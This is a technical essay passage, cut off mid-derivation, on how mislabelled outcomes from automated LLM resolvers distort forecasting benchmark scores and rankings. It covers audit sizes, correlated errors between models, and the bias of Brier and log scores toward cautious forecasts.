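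GPT-4o came out in 2024, well before Gemini 3 Pro, and the audits don't cover any of the models that lead the BTF-3 leaderboard. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but if operators use them to write and screen new questions, those questions may be harder to resolve.

Accuracy also depends on access to evidence. The best single model in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* resolved about 82% of Kalshi questions correctly, but it could not search again when the first results were unhelpful.

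The choice of questions affects the measured error rate in the market tests, as it does with FutureSearch's screened questions. Chainlink's trading threshold favours events that many people follow and reporters cover, so its result is weak evidence of how often automated resolution is wrong on obscure ones. The best way to estimate the error rate for a new benchmark is to audit its own resolver's answers to its own questions.

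### How much an audit can establish

The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of questions checked. If the FutureSearch expert had checked 1,000 questions and found 40 errors, the raw rate would still be 4%, but the interval would be much narrower. The intervals below use the same uniform prior.

| Errors found | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Wrong labels expected per 1,500 questions |
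|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0 to 54 |
| 4 in 100 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% | 24 to 147 |
| 40 in 1,000 | 4.1% | 3.0% to 5.4% | 44 to 81 |

Auditing 1,000 questions instead of 100 would make the interval for the error rate a little over three times narrower, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At 13 minutes per question, the larger audit would take about 217 hours. Even if an audit of 100 questions found no errors, a benchmark of this size could still contain dozens of wrong labels.

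To estimate an error rate near 4% to within one percentage point, an operator would have to check about 1,475 questions, almost the whole FutureSearch set. Estimating only how many labels in that set are wrong would require about 745 checks, because checked labels are no longer uncertain, but this would still take around 160 hours.

These calculations require a random sample. Auditors can find errors faster by checking suspicious labels, but the error rate among those labels doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) uses this targeted approach to re-examine the answer keys of cybersecurity benchmarks. It flags a question when at least half of the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. An automated verifier then found the key wrong for 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked, a figure the study explicitly does not extend to the full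 benchmarks.

Two people reviewed 50 of the verifier's decisions and confirmed 46. Of the other four, two were verifier errors and two couldn't be settled from the evidence. With only 50 decisions, the interval for the share confirmed runs from 81% to 97%. The filter flags questions where models disagree with the key, so it will never flag one where the key and most of the models share a mistake.

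In forecasting benchmarks, a similar place to look for wrong labels may be the questions an agent repeatedly gets wrong. Liptay and colleagues ran a Claude Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Their possible explanations are that the documents lacked the key information, the question was too hard for the agent, or something unlikely happened. A wrong label would produce the same pattern, so it would be sensible to check those 89 questions first, although this would not give an estimate of the overall error rate.

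A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but very little information about where the errors are. Two answer keys could each have 1,500 questions and 60 wrong labels, with the errors scattered throughout one key but confined in the other to 150 questions that require searching a government database. In the second key, 40% of the labels on database questions would be wrong and all the other labels would be correct. An audit of 100 randomly chosen questions would find about four errors in either key. Only about ten of those questions would require the database, and the auditor would miss the difference between the keys unless they had recorded which questions were of that type.

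The audit is also too small to show whether the resolvers miss real events more often than they report false ones, though the Venezuelan sanctions question gives a reason to suspect they do. In a random sample of 100 FutureSearch questions, about 29 would concern events that really happened. If the resolvers missed one of those, the 95% interval for the share of real events they miss would run from 0.8% to 17%.

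Four errors are even weaker evidence of whether the wrong labels favour a particular agent. If each error were equally likely to help either of two agents, all four would help the same one in one audit out of eight. With 40 errors, a split of 27 to 13 or more lopsided would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so an audit that found 40 errors could begin to detect a strong bias but would still miss a mild one.

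## Whether resolvers and agents make the same mistakes

FutureSearch's audit was too small to show whether resolvers and agents get the same questions wrong. Researchers have studied a related problem on a much larger scale with multiple-choice exams, where hundreds of models have answered the same questions and the correct answers are already known.

### Shared wrong answers on exams

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often both picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

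On Hugging Face the average was 42%, compared with about 13% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On HELM it was 60%, compared with 33%. The chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, while the HELM questions have four. Nearly every pair of models exceeded the chance rate, but this is a weak test because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting.

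With other factors held fixed, models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Models with the same base architecture agreed about 8 points more often on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. A benchmark operator who picks a resolver from a different company than the top agents therefore avoids only part of the overlap, because models accurate enough for either job tend to make similar mistakes anyway.

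Public information doesn't always reveal which models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

They also used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. They call this model a judge, but its role is closer to a resolver's because it answers the questions itself. The key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. In several cases, models from the judge's own company gained the most.

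Suppose a model writes the answer key for 100 questions and gets 20 of them wrong. A weaker model gets 40 wrong, including 16 of those 20, and on ten of the 16 it picks the same wrong option as the key. It gains ten marks for those matching errors and loses four on questions where it was right and the key was wrong, so its score rises from 60 to 66. A stronger model gets only ten wrong, all among the same 20, and matches the key's wrong option on six of them. It gains six marks and loses ten, so its score falls from 90 to 86. The stronger model still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. A model related to the one that wrote the key would match more of its wrong options and gain more marks.

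*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar pattern when models grade free-form answers. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. A value of 0 means two models agree no more often than expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 means they always agree.

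Nine models graded the answers of 39 others to questions from a set of 8,707, without a reference answer. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had been right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

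Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. The models in both studies are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

A more recent paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), compares two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, while an ordinary language model can reason before it answers. All five models graded the same material, such as essays and chatbot replies, which people had already rated.

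Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven data sets, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these cases (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive language models from the same three companies still repeated 95% of Jev's errors and 80% of the Decider's.

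Some of these errors are debatable. Seventy-two of Jev's 84 errors came from data sets with several human raters per item, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those 72. Shared training could also explain part of the overlap, at least for the Decider, because some of its training labels came from a model closely related to the OpenAI model in the comparison. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a resolver with a different design will make different mistakes.

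A faulty answer key can also make models look more alike than they are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 models and found that the models erred on the same items in the same direction. It lists errors in the key as one possible cause, along with similar training text and the way the items were built. When the key is wrong on an item, all the models that answered it correctly appear to share a mistake. If 3% of an exam's key is wrong and two good models are both marked wrong on the same 10% of the questions, up to three in ten of their shared mistakes could be correct answers.

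### Measuring shared errors on yes/no questions

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This measure doesn't work for most forecasting questions, because they are yes/no questions. Two models that are both wrong on a yes/no question must have given the same answer, so every pair agrees 100% of the time. For these questions, the useful comparison is whether the models are wrong on the same ones. The similarity measure of Goel and colleagues also reduces to this comparison when there are only two options and the models give answers without probabilities.

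A suitable measure is the correlation between two error indicators. The first is 1 when the resolver's label is wrong and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 when the agent's forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, judged against the true outcome, and 0 otherwise. If the resolver's error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the agent's is $q$, the correlation is

$$\phi=\frac{P(\text{both wrong})-\varepsilon q}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,q(1-q)}}$$

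Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the resolver mislabels 50, and the agent gets 200 wrong. The agent's true accuracy is 80% in every row of the table.

| Questions on which both are wrong | Correlation | Agent's accuracy according to the key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 77% |
| 25 | 0.17 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.46 | 85% |

Suppose a resolver mislabels 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an agent gets 200 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about ten questions, and the agent's score will fall three percentage points below its true accuracy. If the agent is wrong on half of the mislabelled questions, its gains and losses cancel out. If it is wrong on all 50, it gains five points. Because the agent makes four times as many errors as the resolver, the correlation between their errors can't go above 0.46, so a correlation that looks modest can mean that the agent shares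 every one of the resolver's errors. It is therefore better to publish the error counts as well.

A positive correlation doesn't prove that the errors have a common cause. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 events happen, and the resolver misses 30 of them and makes no other mistakes. The agent is wrong on half of the events that happen and a tenth of those that don't, regardless of what the resolver finds. The two then share 15 errors, more than twice the 6.6 expected from their overall error rates, and the correlation is 0.12. Among the events that happen, the correlation disappears, because the agent is wrong on half of those the resolver missed and half of those it caught. The overall correlation arises because both systems do worse on events that happen than on those that don't. The shared errors still affect the agent's score.

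Correlations between forecast errors also need careful interpretation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any two models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If neither model foresaw an event, both errors are large, even if the models reasoned differently.

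Suppose 30% of events happen and two forecasters pick numbers at random around 30%, with a standard deviation of ten points, independently of each other and of the events. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.95, so the 0.77 correlation is weak evidence of shared reasoning. That correlation also covers only forecasters' errors, since Metaculus decided the outcomes without using these models.

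### How a forecast could share an error with a later lookup

An agent forecasting in October has to estimate the chance of something that nobody can yet check, while a resolver in January can look up the answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* likens the resolver's task to fact-checking. Many forecasts are wrong only because the future was uncertain, and a resolver need not repeat those errors once the result is public.

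One example from FABench is the question of whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. Agents put the chance between 72% and 99%, because nearly all the published box-office forecasts were well above that figure. The film took $43.1 million. Wang and colleagues describe this as following a public consensus that proves wrong, one of three kinds of agent error they found by reading research records. A resolver would probably avoid this error, because it would only need to look up the opening figure. It could make the same error if its search returned only the old forecasts, as happened with the Kalshi question on the S&P 500.

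An agent and a resolver are more likely to make the same mistake when something that misled the agent is still there when the resolver answers the question. This could be a lack of news coverage, an ambiguous rule, a misleading source or a false statement in the question.

Thin news coverage can lead forecasters and resolvers to make the same mistake. FutureSearch told its forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo and to be more sceptical if most of the period had passed without news. This is usually good advice, but it leads to a low forecast for an obscure event. If the event happens anyway and gets little coverage, the resolver may also miss it and record NO, and the low forecast then gets a good score. This could have happened with the Venezuelan sanctions question.

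The average forecasts give some evidence against a general shared lean towards NO. The five models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, although only 29% of the questions resolved YES. Missed events can't easily explain this gap, because the resolvers would have had to miss an event in about eight of every 100 questions, and the audit of 100 questions found one such error. The models could still have given low forecasts for the particular events that the resolvers missed.

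Ambiguous rules can lead the resolver and the agents to make the same mistake, because both read the same rules. FutureSearch told both its resolvers and its forecasters to pay close attention to the exact wording. A model that reads a sentence too narrowly when resolving a question will probably read it the same way when forecasting, and its forecast will then match the wrong label.

Another of FABench's error types fits this route well. Agents had to forecast whether the U.S. Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. When they had access to both the news archive and the web, none put the chance above 35%. In the records that Wang and colleagues checked, the models applied a gold coin's months-long production schedule to every Trump coin and missed a $1 coin that the Mint released quickly and without notice. A resolver that made the same mistake would check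 on the gold coin, find that it wasn't out yet, and record NO.

Checking the wording in advance may not remove much of this risk. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, four models read the rules of 1,098 Polymarket markets and predicted which ones traders would dispute. Half were disputed, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the best model reached 57%. The same data could show whether models misread contested rules in the same way. DeepSeek V3.1 disagreed with the final ruling on 27 of 259 disputed markets, and Qwen Max on 28. If those disagreements were unrelated, the two models would share about three of them, but the study doesn't report how many they shared.

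An agent and a resolver can make the same mistake because many pages that the agent reads are still online when the resolver searches. For example, FutureSearch's instructions to forecasters cite two figures for Ukrainian debt. Trading Economics reported 1.84 billion hryvnias and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported 7 billion, because they used different definitions. If a question's rules name the IMF but the agent and the resolver each use the first figure they find, both can be wrong.

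In the third of FABench's error types, agents trusted an unofficial report over a newer official statement. The question was whether India's space agency would launch its uncrewed Gaganyaan G1 mission by 15 September. When agents could search only the web, four of the eight models put the chance between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window circulating on social media, even though the head of the programme had more recently said the launch would come at the end of 2026 or later. The launch didn't happen in time. A resolver would probably get this question right, because a launch would have made the news. But a resolver with the same habit could still get a figure or a list of awards wrong, especially if it relies on search snippets as the Gemini resolvers did.

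In the FutureSearch ranking, however, a shared search habit probably doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's first place. Google released the model too late for it to do its own research in October, so Bosse and colleagues gave it the research that GPT-5 had collected. If Gemini 3 Pro tends to stop searching too early, this affected the labels but not its own forecasts. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini also used GPT-5's research, so all three lacked anything GPT-5 had missed. Gemini 3 Pro could still have gained from interpreting the rules or the evidence the same way as resolver and as forecaster.

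The agents and the resolver also receive the same background text from the question writer, so a false statement in it can mislead both. Suppose the text says that an agency has made three awards so far this year when it has made four. An agent and a resolver that both start counting from three will end up one short, and an agent that finds the correct figure may score worse as a result. If every agent accepts the false figure, the mistake should have little effect on the ranking.

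The route is plausible but less well supported, because none of FABench's three error types involves a false premise. However, FABench's review would have had difficulty catching a false premise, since the reviewing agent had no web search and could spot unclear wording more easily than a wrong fact.

These examples can't show how common each route is, because Wang and colleagues traced only eight questions, chosen from those where retrieval had clearly changed the forecasts or where agents had done badly. FABench also took its labels from official sources, so the examples can't show whether a resolver failed on the same questions.

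### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a resolver's wrong labels on forecasting questions with the forecasts of the agents ranked using those labels. The Kalshi study found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three resolvers, but all three resolvers read the same search results, and the study included no forecasts. FutureSearch has most of the data needed for the comparison, but its audit found only two wrong yes/no labels, and Bosse and colleagues don't report one.

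A larger audit could show whether resolvers and agents tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose an agent is wrong on 20% of questions overall but on 40% of the mislabelled ones. An audit would need to find about 36 wrong labels to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At FutureSearch's estimated error rate, that would mean checking around 730 random questions, which would take experts about 160 hours.

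Starting from questions whose answers are already known might take less work. Researchers could run a resolver with ordinary web search on FABench's 254 agent-written questions, compare its labels with the official outcomes, and check how the eight agents had forecast the questions the resolver got wrong. A 5% error rate would produce only about a dozen wrong labels, and perhaps there would be fewer because official releases are easy to find, so researchers would need several such question sets.

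## What errors unrelated to the agents do to scores

Without data on how far the mistakes of resolvers and agents overlap, the mildest starting assumption is that the resolver errs at random, whatever the agents answered. Such errors affect all agents equally and, on average, don't change their ranking by accuracy on yes/no questions. But they can change rankings by the Brier score or the log score, placing a cautious agent above a better one.

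### Accuracy keeps its order

Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and an agent is right with probability $a$. The agent earns a mark when it and the label are both right or both wrong. Its expected recorded accuracy is

$$a_{\text{rec}}=(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon(1-a)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)a$$

At $\varepsilon$ = 5%, an agent with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77%, and one with 70% scores 68%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to nine, but the better agent still has the higher expected score, as it does at any error rate below 50%.

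Dorner and Hardt derive the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, by looking only at the questions on which two classifiers disagree. The other questions don't affect the lead, because either both classifiers get a mark or neither does. When the classifiers disagree, a wrong label moves a mark from the correct classifier to the incorrect one, which changes the lead by two marks.

Under the formula, even a perfect agent can expect to score only 95% if 5% of labels are wrong at random. If an agent scores well above that on a long test, either the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is too high or the errors aren't independent of the agent's answers.

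A smaller lead takes more questions to detect. Suppose two agents disagree on 20% of questions and the better one is right on 60% of those. Its lead is four points, which is twice the standard error after about 500 questions. When 5% of the labels are wrong, the agents disagree just as often, so the comparison is about as noisy, but the expected lead falls to 3.6 points and reaching twice the standard error takes about 610 questions. The number of questions needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels. This is 23% more questions at $\varepsilon$ = 5%, 56% more at 10%, and 2.8 times as many at 20%.

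Measuring a single agent's accuracy can take more questions. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) calculates how many noisily labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item, assuming a known error rate and a labeller independent of the classifier. It finds that the number can be surprisingly low at realistic error rates. Under the same assumptions, with 5% of labels wrong, the formula above gives about 1.4 items for an agent with 80% accuracy. It gives about seven for an agent with 99% accuracy, because most of the answers marked wrong for that agent are actually correct.

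Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from user feedback or outside adjudicators contain more errors than the best spam filters make. If a key is wrong on 2% of messages, filters with true error rates of 0.5% and 1% will appear to have error rates of about 2.5% and 3.0%. The better filter still ranks first on average, but the scores no longer show that it makes half as many mistakes as the other.

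### The Brier score favours caution

For a forecast $p$ and a true outcome $y$, the Brier penalty is $(p-y)^2$ if the label is right and $(p-1+y)^2$ if it is wrong. Whichever outcome is the true one, these two penalties add up to $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals $1-2p(1-p)$. The penalty under a wrong label is therefore $1-2p(1-p)$ minus the penalty under the right one. If $B$ is the agent's Brier score under correct labels and $E[\cdot]$ means the average over questions, the expected recorded score is

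$$B_{\text{rec}}=(1-\varepsilon)B+\varepsilon\bigl(1-2E[p(1-p)]-B\bigr)=(1-2\varepsilon)B+\varepsilon\bigl(1-2E[p(1-p)]\bigr)$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ measures how cautious a forecast is. It is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Lower Brier scores are better, so the last term helps agents whose forecasts stay close to 50%.

The order survives if every agent is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. On the questions where such an agent says $p$, its average Brier score is $p(1-p)$, so $E[p(1-p)]$ equals $B$ and the formula reduces to

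$$B_{\text{rec}}=(1-4\varepsilon)B+\varepsilon$$

At $\varepsilon$ = 5%, calibrated agents keep their order and 80% of the gap between them.

Real agents are not perfectly calibrated, so a cautious agent can rank above a better but bolder one. Suppose the bold agent's $p(1-p)$ averages 0.08, as if it always said 9% or 91%, and the cautious agent's averages 0.14, as if it always said 17% or 83%. At $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the cautious agent gains 2 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.006 on the bold one, while any true lead shrinks to nine-tenths of its size. The bold agent will therefore rank below the cautious one if its true lead is less than about 0.0067.

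That is about the size of some gaps on real leaderboards. In the FutureSearch ranking, GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini by 0.006. If GPT-5 were the more cautious of the two by the margin in this example, a 5% rate of random errors would be enough to produce its whole lead. Under the same assumption, Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 0.015 over GPT-5 would shrink to a true lead of 0.01.

The number of questions needed can also rise by far more than 23%. With correct labels, about 340 questions were enough to separate the earlier pair of forecasters, who gave 70% and 60% for events with a real chance of 70%. With 5% of labels wrong, 68% of the events are marked YES on average, the better forecaster's expected advantage falls from 0.01 to 0.006, and the comparison takes about 970 questions.

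Accuracy avoids this problem because an agent is marked correct under exactly one of the two possible labels. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a related result for training. If a model's penalties over all possible labels add up to a constant, uniform label errors don't change which model is best, provided the errors aren't too frequent. The paper calls such penalties symmetric. *RoLNiP* (2023) lists squared error and log loss among the penalties that aren't symmetric.

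A strictly proper score can't be symmetric. If the penalties for YES and NO always added up to the same number, lowering one would raise the other by the same amount. An agent whose belief in YES was even slightly above 50% would then minimize its expected penalty by making the YES penalty as small as possible, so it would give the same forecast whether its belief was 51% or 99%. Benchmark designers who want honest probabilities therefore have to accept some sensitivity to random label errors.

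A strictly proper score rewards forecasting the label, so when 5% of labels are wrong, the best forecast is 68% for an event with a 70% chance and 95% for an event that is certain. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) notes the same effect in training, and *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) describes it in weather forecasting, where instruments and observers supply the labels.

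Ferro adds that changes in the quality of the observations can hide real changes in forecasting skill. The effect could be large when a benchmark switches to a better resolver. A calibrated agent with a true Brier score of 0.14 would score 0.162 if 5% of labels were wrong and 0.149 if 2% were, so it would appear to improve by 0.013 without having changed.

A question that should have been annulled has no true outcome, so its label can't be the opposite of the right one. If the label is effectively a coin toss, the question adds nothing to the expected accuracy gap. A share $u$ of such questions therefore multiplies the gap by $1-u$, a milder reduction than $1-2\varepsilon$. The Brier score is still better for cautious agents on these questions, because the expected penalty is lowest for an agent that forecasts 50%. Half of the errors in FutureSearch's audit were missed annulments.

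### The log score magnifies it

The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that an agent gave to the recorded outcome, so lower is again better. Let $t$ be the probability the agent gave to the true outcome. A wrong label replaces $-\ln t$ with $-\ln(1-t)$, and the expected recorded score is

$$L_{\text{rec}}=L+\varepsilon\,E\!\left[\ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right]$$

Writing the Brier score the same way gives $B_{\text{rec}}=B+\varepsilon\,E[2t-1]$. One wrong label can add at most 1 to a Brier penalty, but the amount it adds to a log penalty grows without limit as $t$ approaches 100%.

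In the table, each agent gives the same forecast for every event. Every event happens, but 5% of the labels are wrong. The agent that forecasts 99.9% is the best forecaster.

| Forecast | Brier, correct labels | Brier, 5% wrong | Log, correct labels | Log, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.0000 | 0.0499 | 0.001 | 0.346 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0491 | 0.010 | 0.240 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
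| 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.105 | 0.215 |

The agent that says 95% wrongly ranks first under both scores. Under the Brier score the differences are small, and the agents that say 99% and 99.9% still beat the one that says 90%. Under the log score both lose to the 90% agent, and the best forecaster comes last by a wide margin.

Many people who use the log score cap extreme forecasts to limit the damage. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with different scores as the reward and tested them on 965 questions about news events. They raised probabilities below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered those above 99.9% to 99.9%, which limits the log penalty on one forecast to about 6.9.

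Even with that cap, one wrong label can matter. The copy trained on the log score beat the copy trained on the Brier score by 0.0053 on the log measure. If one copy had consistently said 99.9% on a mislabelled question and the other 50%, that error would have moved the gap by about 0.007. A cap protects against bad labels, but it also disadvantages the best forecasters somewhat, because it removes the reward for knowing that something is almost certain.

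### When the resolver misses real events

So far YES and NO labels have been equally likely to be wrong, which won't hold for a resolver that records NO after an empty search. Let $r_1$ be the chance that it labels a real event NO, and $r_0$ the chance that it labels a non-event YES. If a share $\pi$ of the events happen, and an agent is right on a share $h$ of those and a share $c$ of the rest, its recorded accuracy is

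$$a_{\text{rec}}=\pi\bigl[r_1+(1-2r_1)h\bigr]+(1-\pi)\bigl[r_0+(1-2r_0)c\bigr]$$

A high $r_1$ reduces the credit for predicting events and leaves the credit for predicting non-events alone.

Errors unrelated to the agents can reverse a ranking by accuracy. Suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen. Agent A predicts 200 of them and raises 100 false alarms, so it is right 800 times. Agent B predicts 150 and raises 60 false alarms, so it is right 790 times. The resolver misses a fifth of the real events at random and makes no other mistakes, so 6% of its labels are wrong. A's lead on the 300 real events shrinks from 50 to 30, while B keeps its lead of 40 on the other 700, so B wins by 790 to 780.

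*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a classifier with the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest possible accuracy on clean ones, even when error rates differ between classes, provided that the correct label remains the most likely one. This does not contradict the point above, because the theorem concerns only the best possible classifier, and A and B are both far from that. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) requires the expected score against the noisy outcome to rise whenever the expected score against the truth does, a stricter condition that covers every comparison. Accuracy meets this condition when the two error rates are equal but generally fails it when they differ.

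For the Brier score, let $\bar p_1$ be an agent's average forecast on events that happened and $\bar p_0$ its average on those that didn't. Then

$$B_{\text{rec}}=B+\pi r_1(2\bar p_1-1)+(1-\pi)r_0(1-2\bar p_0)$$

If 30% of events happen and the resolver misses 15% of those, the errors add 0.018 to the score of an agent whose forecasts for the events that happened averaged 70%, and nothing to the score of an agent that averaged 50%. That 0.018 difference is larger than the gap between first and second place in the FutureSearch ranking. For the log score, the average log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, replaces $2\bar p_1-1$ for missed events, and its negative replaces $1-2\bar p_0$ for false ones.

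According to *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency* (Potvin, Broyles and colleagues, 2022), many tornadoes go unreported because nobody is there to see them, and the gaps in rural areas make tornado warnings harder to evaluate. A correct warning counts as a false alarm if nobody reports the tornado. Similarly, an agent that correctly predicts an obscure sanctions notice can lose points if the model resolving the question misses the notice.

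*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) shows that such disagreements can change a real ranking. It scores forecasts of record-breaking heat in 2022 against two standard reconstructions of the weather, ERA5 and HRES-fc0. ERA5 contains about 623,000 records and HRES-fc0 about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Against HRES-fc0, two AI models had better Brier scores than the physics-based European forecasting system. Against ERA5, the physics-based system scored better on forecasts made three days ahead. Most of the AI models' deficit came from records found only in HRES-fc0. The AI models had given these records much higher probabilities than the physics-based system had, and those forecasts counted as false alarms under ERA5.

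The AI models were ahead again when scored against a third source, readings from 5,778 weather stations. But the disagreements between the two reconstructions were not independent of the forecasts, because developers had fine-tuned both AI models on HRES-fc0. So although the example shows how missing events can affect a score, the formulas for independent errors would not predict the size of the effect.

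These formulas hold only if the label is unrelated to the forecast once the true outcome is known. According to the weather study, this condition generally fails when an event is defined as a measurement crossing a threshold. Forecasting benchmarks contain many such questions, like the one about coal's share of US electricity. Labels are most likely to be wrong when the measurement lands near the threshold, and good agents may also stay near 50% on those questions. A wrong label barely changes the score of a forecast near 50%, so these errors would do less harm than the formulas suggest.

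### Sampling error hides all this

On most leaderboards, the luck of which questions were asked matters more than random label errors. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on 500 software engineering tasks and had 173 entries at the time. They drew 268 tasks at random 5,000 times, with repeats allowed within each draw, and ranked all the entries on each draw. They gave each entry a range covering at least 80% of the ranks it had held, and grouped entries whose ranges had a rank in common.

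Thirteen entries were in the leading group. The two entries tied for first place, at 79.2%, each came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the next entry came first in 26%. Using 95% ranges enlarged the leading group to 24 entries.

The top score is also likely to be too high, because an entry reaches first place partly by luck. Xu and colleagues call this the winner's curse and estimate it at 0.9 percentage points on this benchmark. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than that.

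Random label errors have little effect by comparison. If two entries disagree on a fifth of 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about two points. Randomly misrecording 5% of the results would shrink a two-point lead to 1.8 points, a change too small to detect on a test of that size.

The advantage that random errors give cautious agents under the Brier score is closer in size to sampling error. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that a forecasting benchmark needs about 350 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting an agent that beats the market price by 0.02, and about four times as many for an edge of 0.01. By the same arithmetic, a set of 1,500 questions gives the same chance of detecting an edge of just under 0.01. Random errors of 5% reversed the bold and cautious agents only when the bold agent's true lead was below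 0.0067, so sampling error would usually obscure a reversal on a set of that size. The errors would still make real differences harder to detect, because they would cut a true lead of 0.01 for the bold agent to 0.003.

Larger benchmarks reduce sampling error but don't remove this distortion. Suppose the bold agent is better by 0.004 but, with 5% of labels wrong, appears worse by 0.0024 on average. If the per-question difference between the agents' scores has a standard deviation of 0.09, the 95% interval from 1,500 questions runs from 0.0070 in favour of the cautious agent to 0.0022 in favour of the bold one, which is inconclusive. With 15,000 questions, the whole interval favours the cautious agent, by between 0.0010 and 0.0038.

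Resampling the questions can't reveal the problem, because each question keeps its label, even a wrong one, every time it is drawn. The spread across resamples shows how much the ranking depends on which questions were chosen, including any extra noise from random errors, but the resampled gaps are centred on the recorded gap instead of the true one. Xu and colleagues state that their analysis takes the judges' decisions as given, and that variation from running the judges again needs a separate assessment.

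Splitting the questions into two halves doesn't help either, because both halves would have about the same error rate. With 7,500 questions in each half, the cautious agent would usually win both, and the agreement between them would look like confirmation. Xu and colleagues rightly used such splits to test their correction for luck, since luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other.

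## When errors that favour some agents reverse a ranking

Random errors in the answer key shrink the measured lead of the better of two agents. Errors that tend to fall on questions where it outperformed the weaker agent can put the weaker agent ahead. Whether they do depends on the true gap between the agents, the error rate, and how differently the two performed on the mislabelled questions.

### The reversal condition

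Let $a_i$ be agent $i$'s true accuracy over all the questions and $m_i$ its true accuracy on the mislabelled ones, which make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the set. On a yes/no question, a wrong label takes a mark from an agent that was right and gives one to an agent that was wrong. Agent $i$ therefore loses $\varepsilon m_i$ and gains $\varepsilon(1-m_i)$, and its recorded accuracy is $a_i+\varepsilon(1-2m_i)$. Subtracting agent 2's score from agent 1's gives

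$$a_1^{\text{rec}}-a_2^{\text{rec}}=(a_1-a_2)-2\varepsilon\,(m_1-m_2)$$

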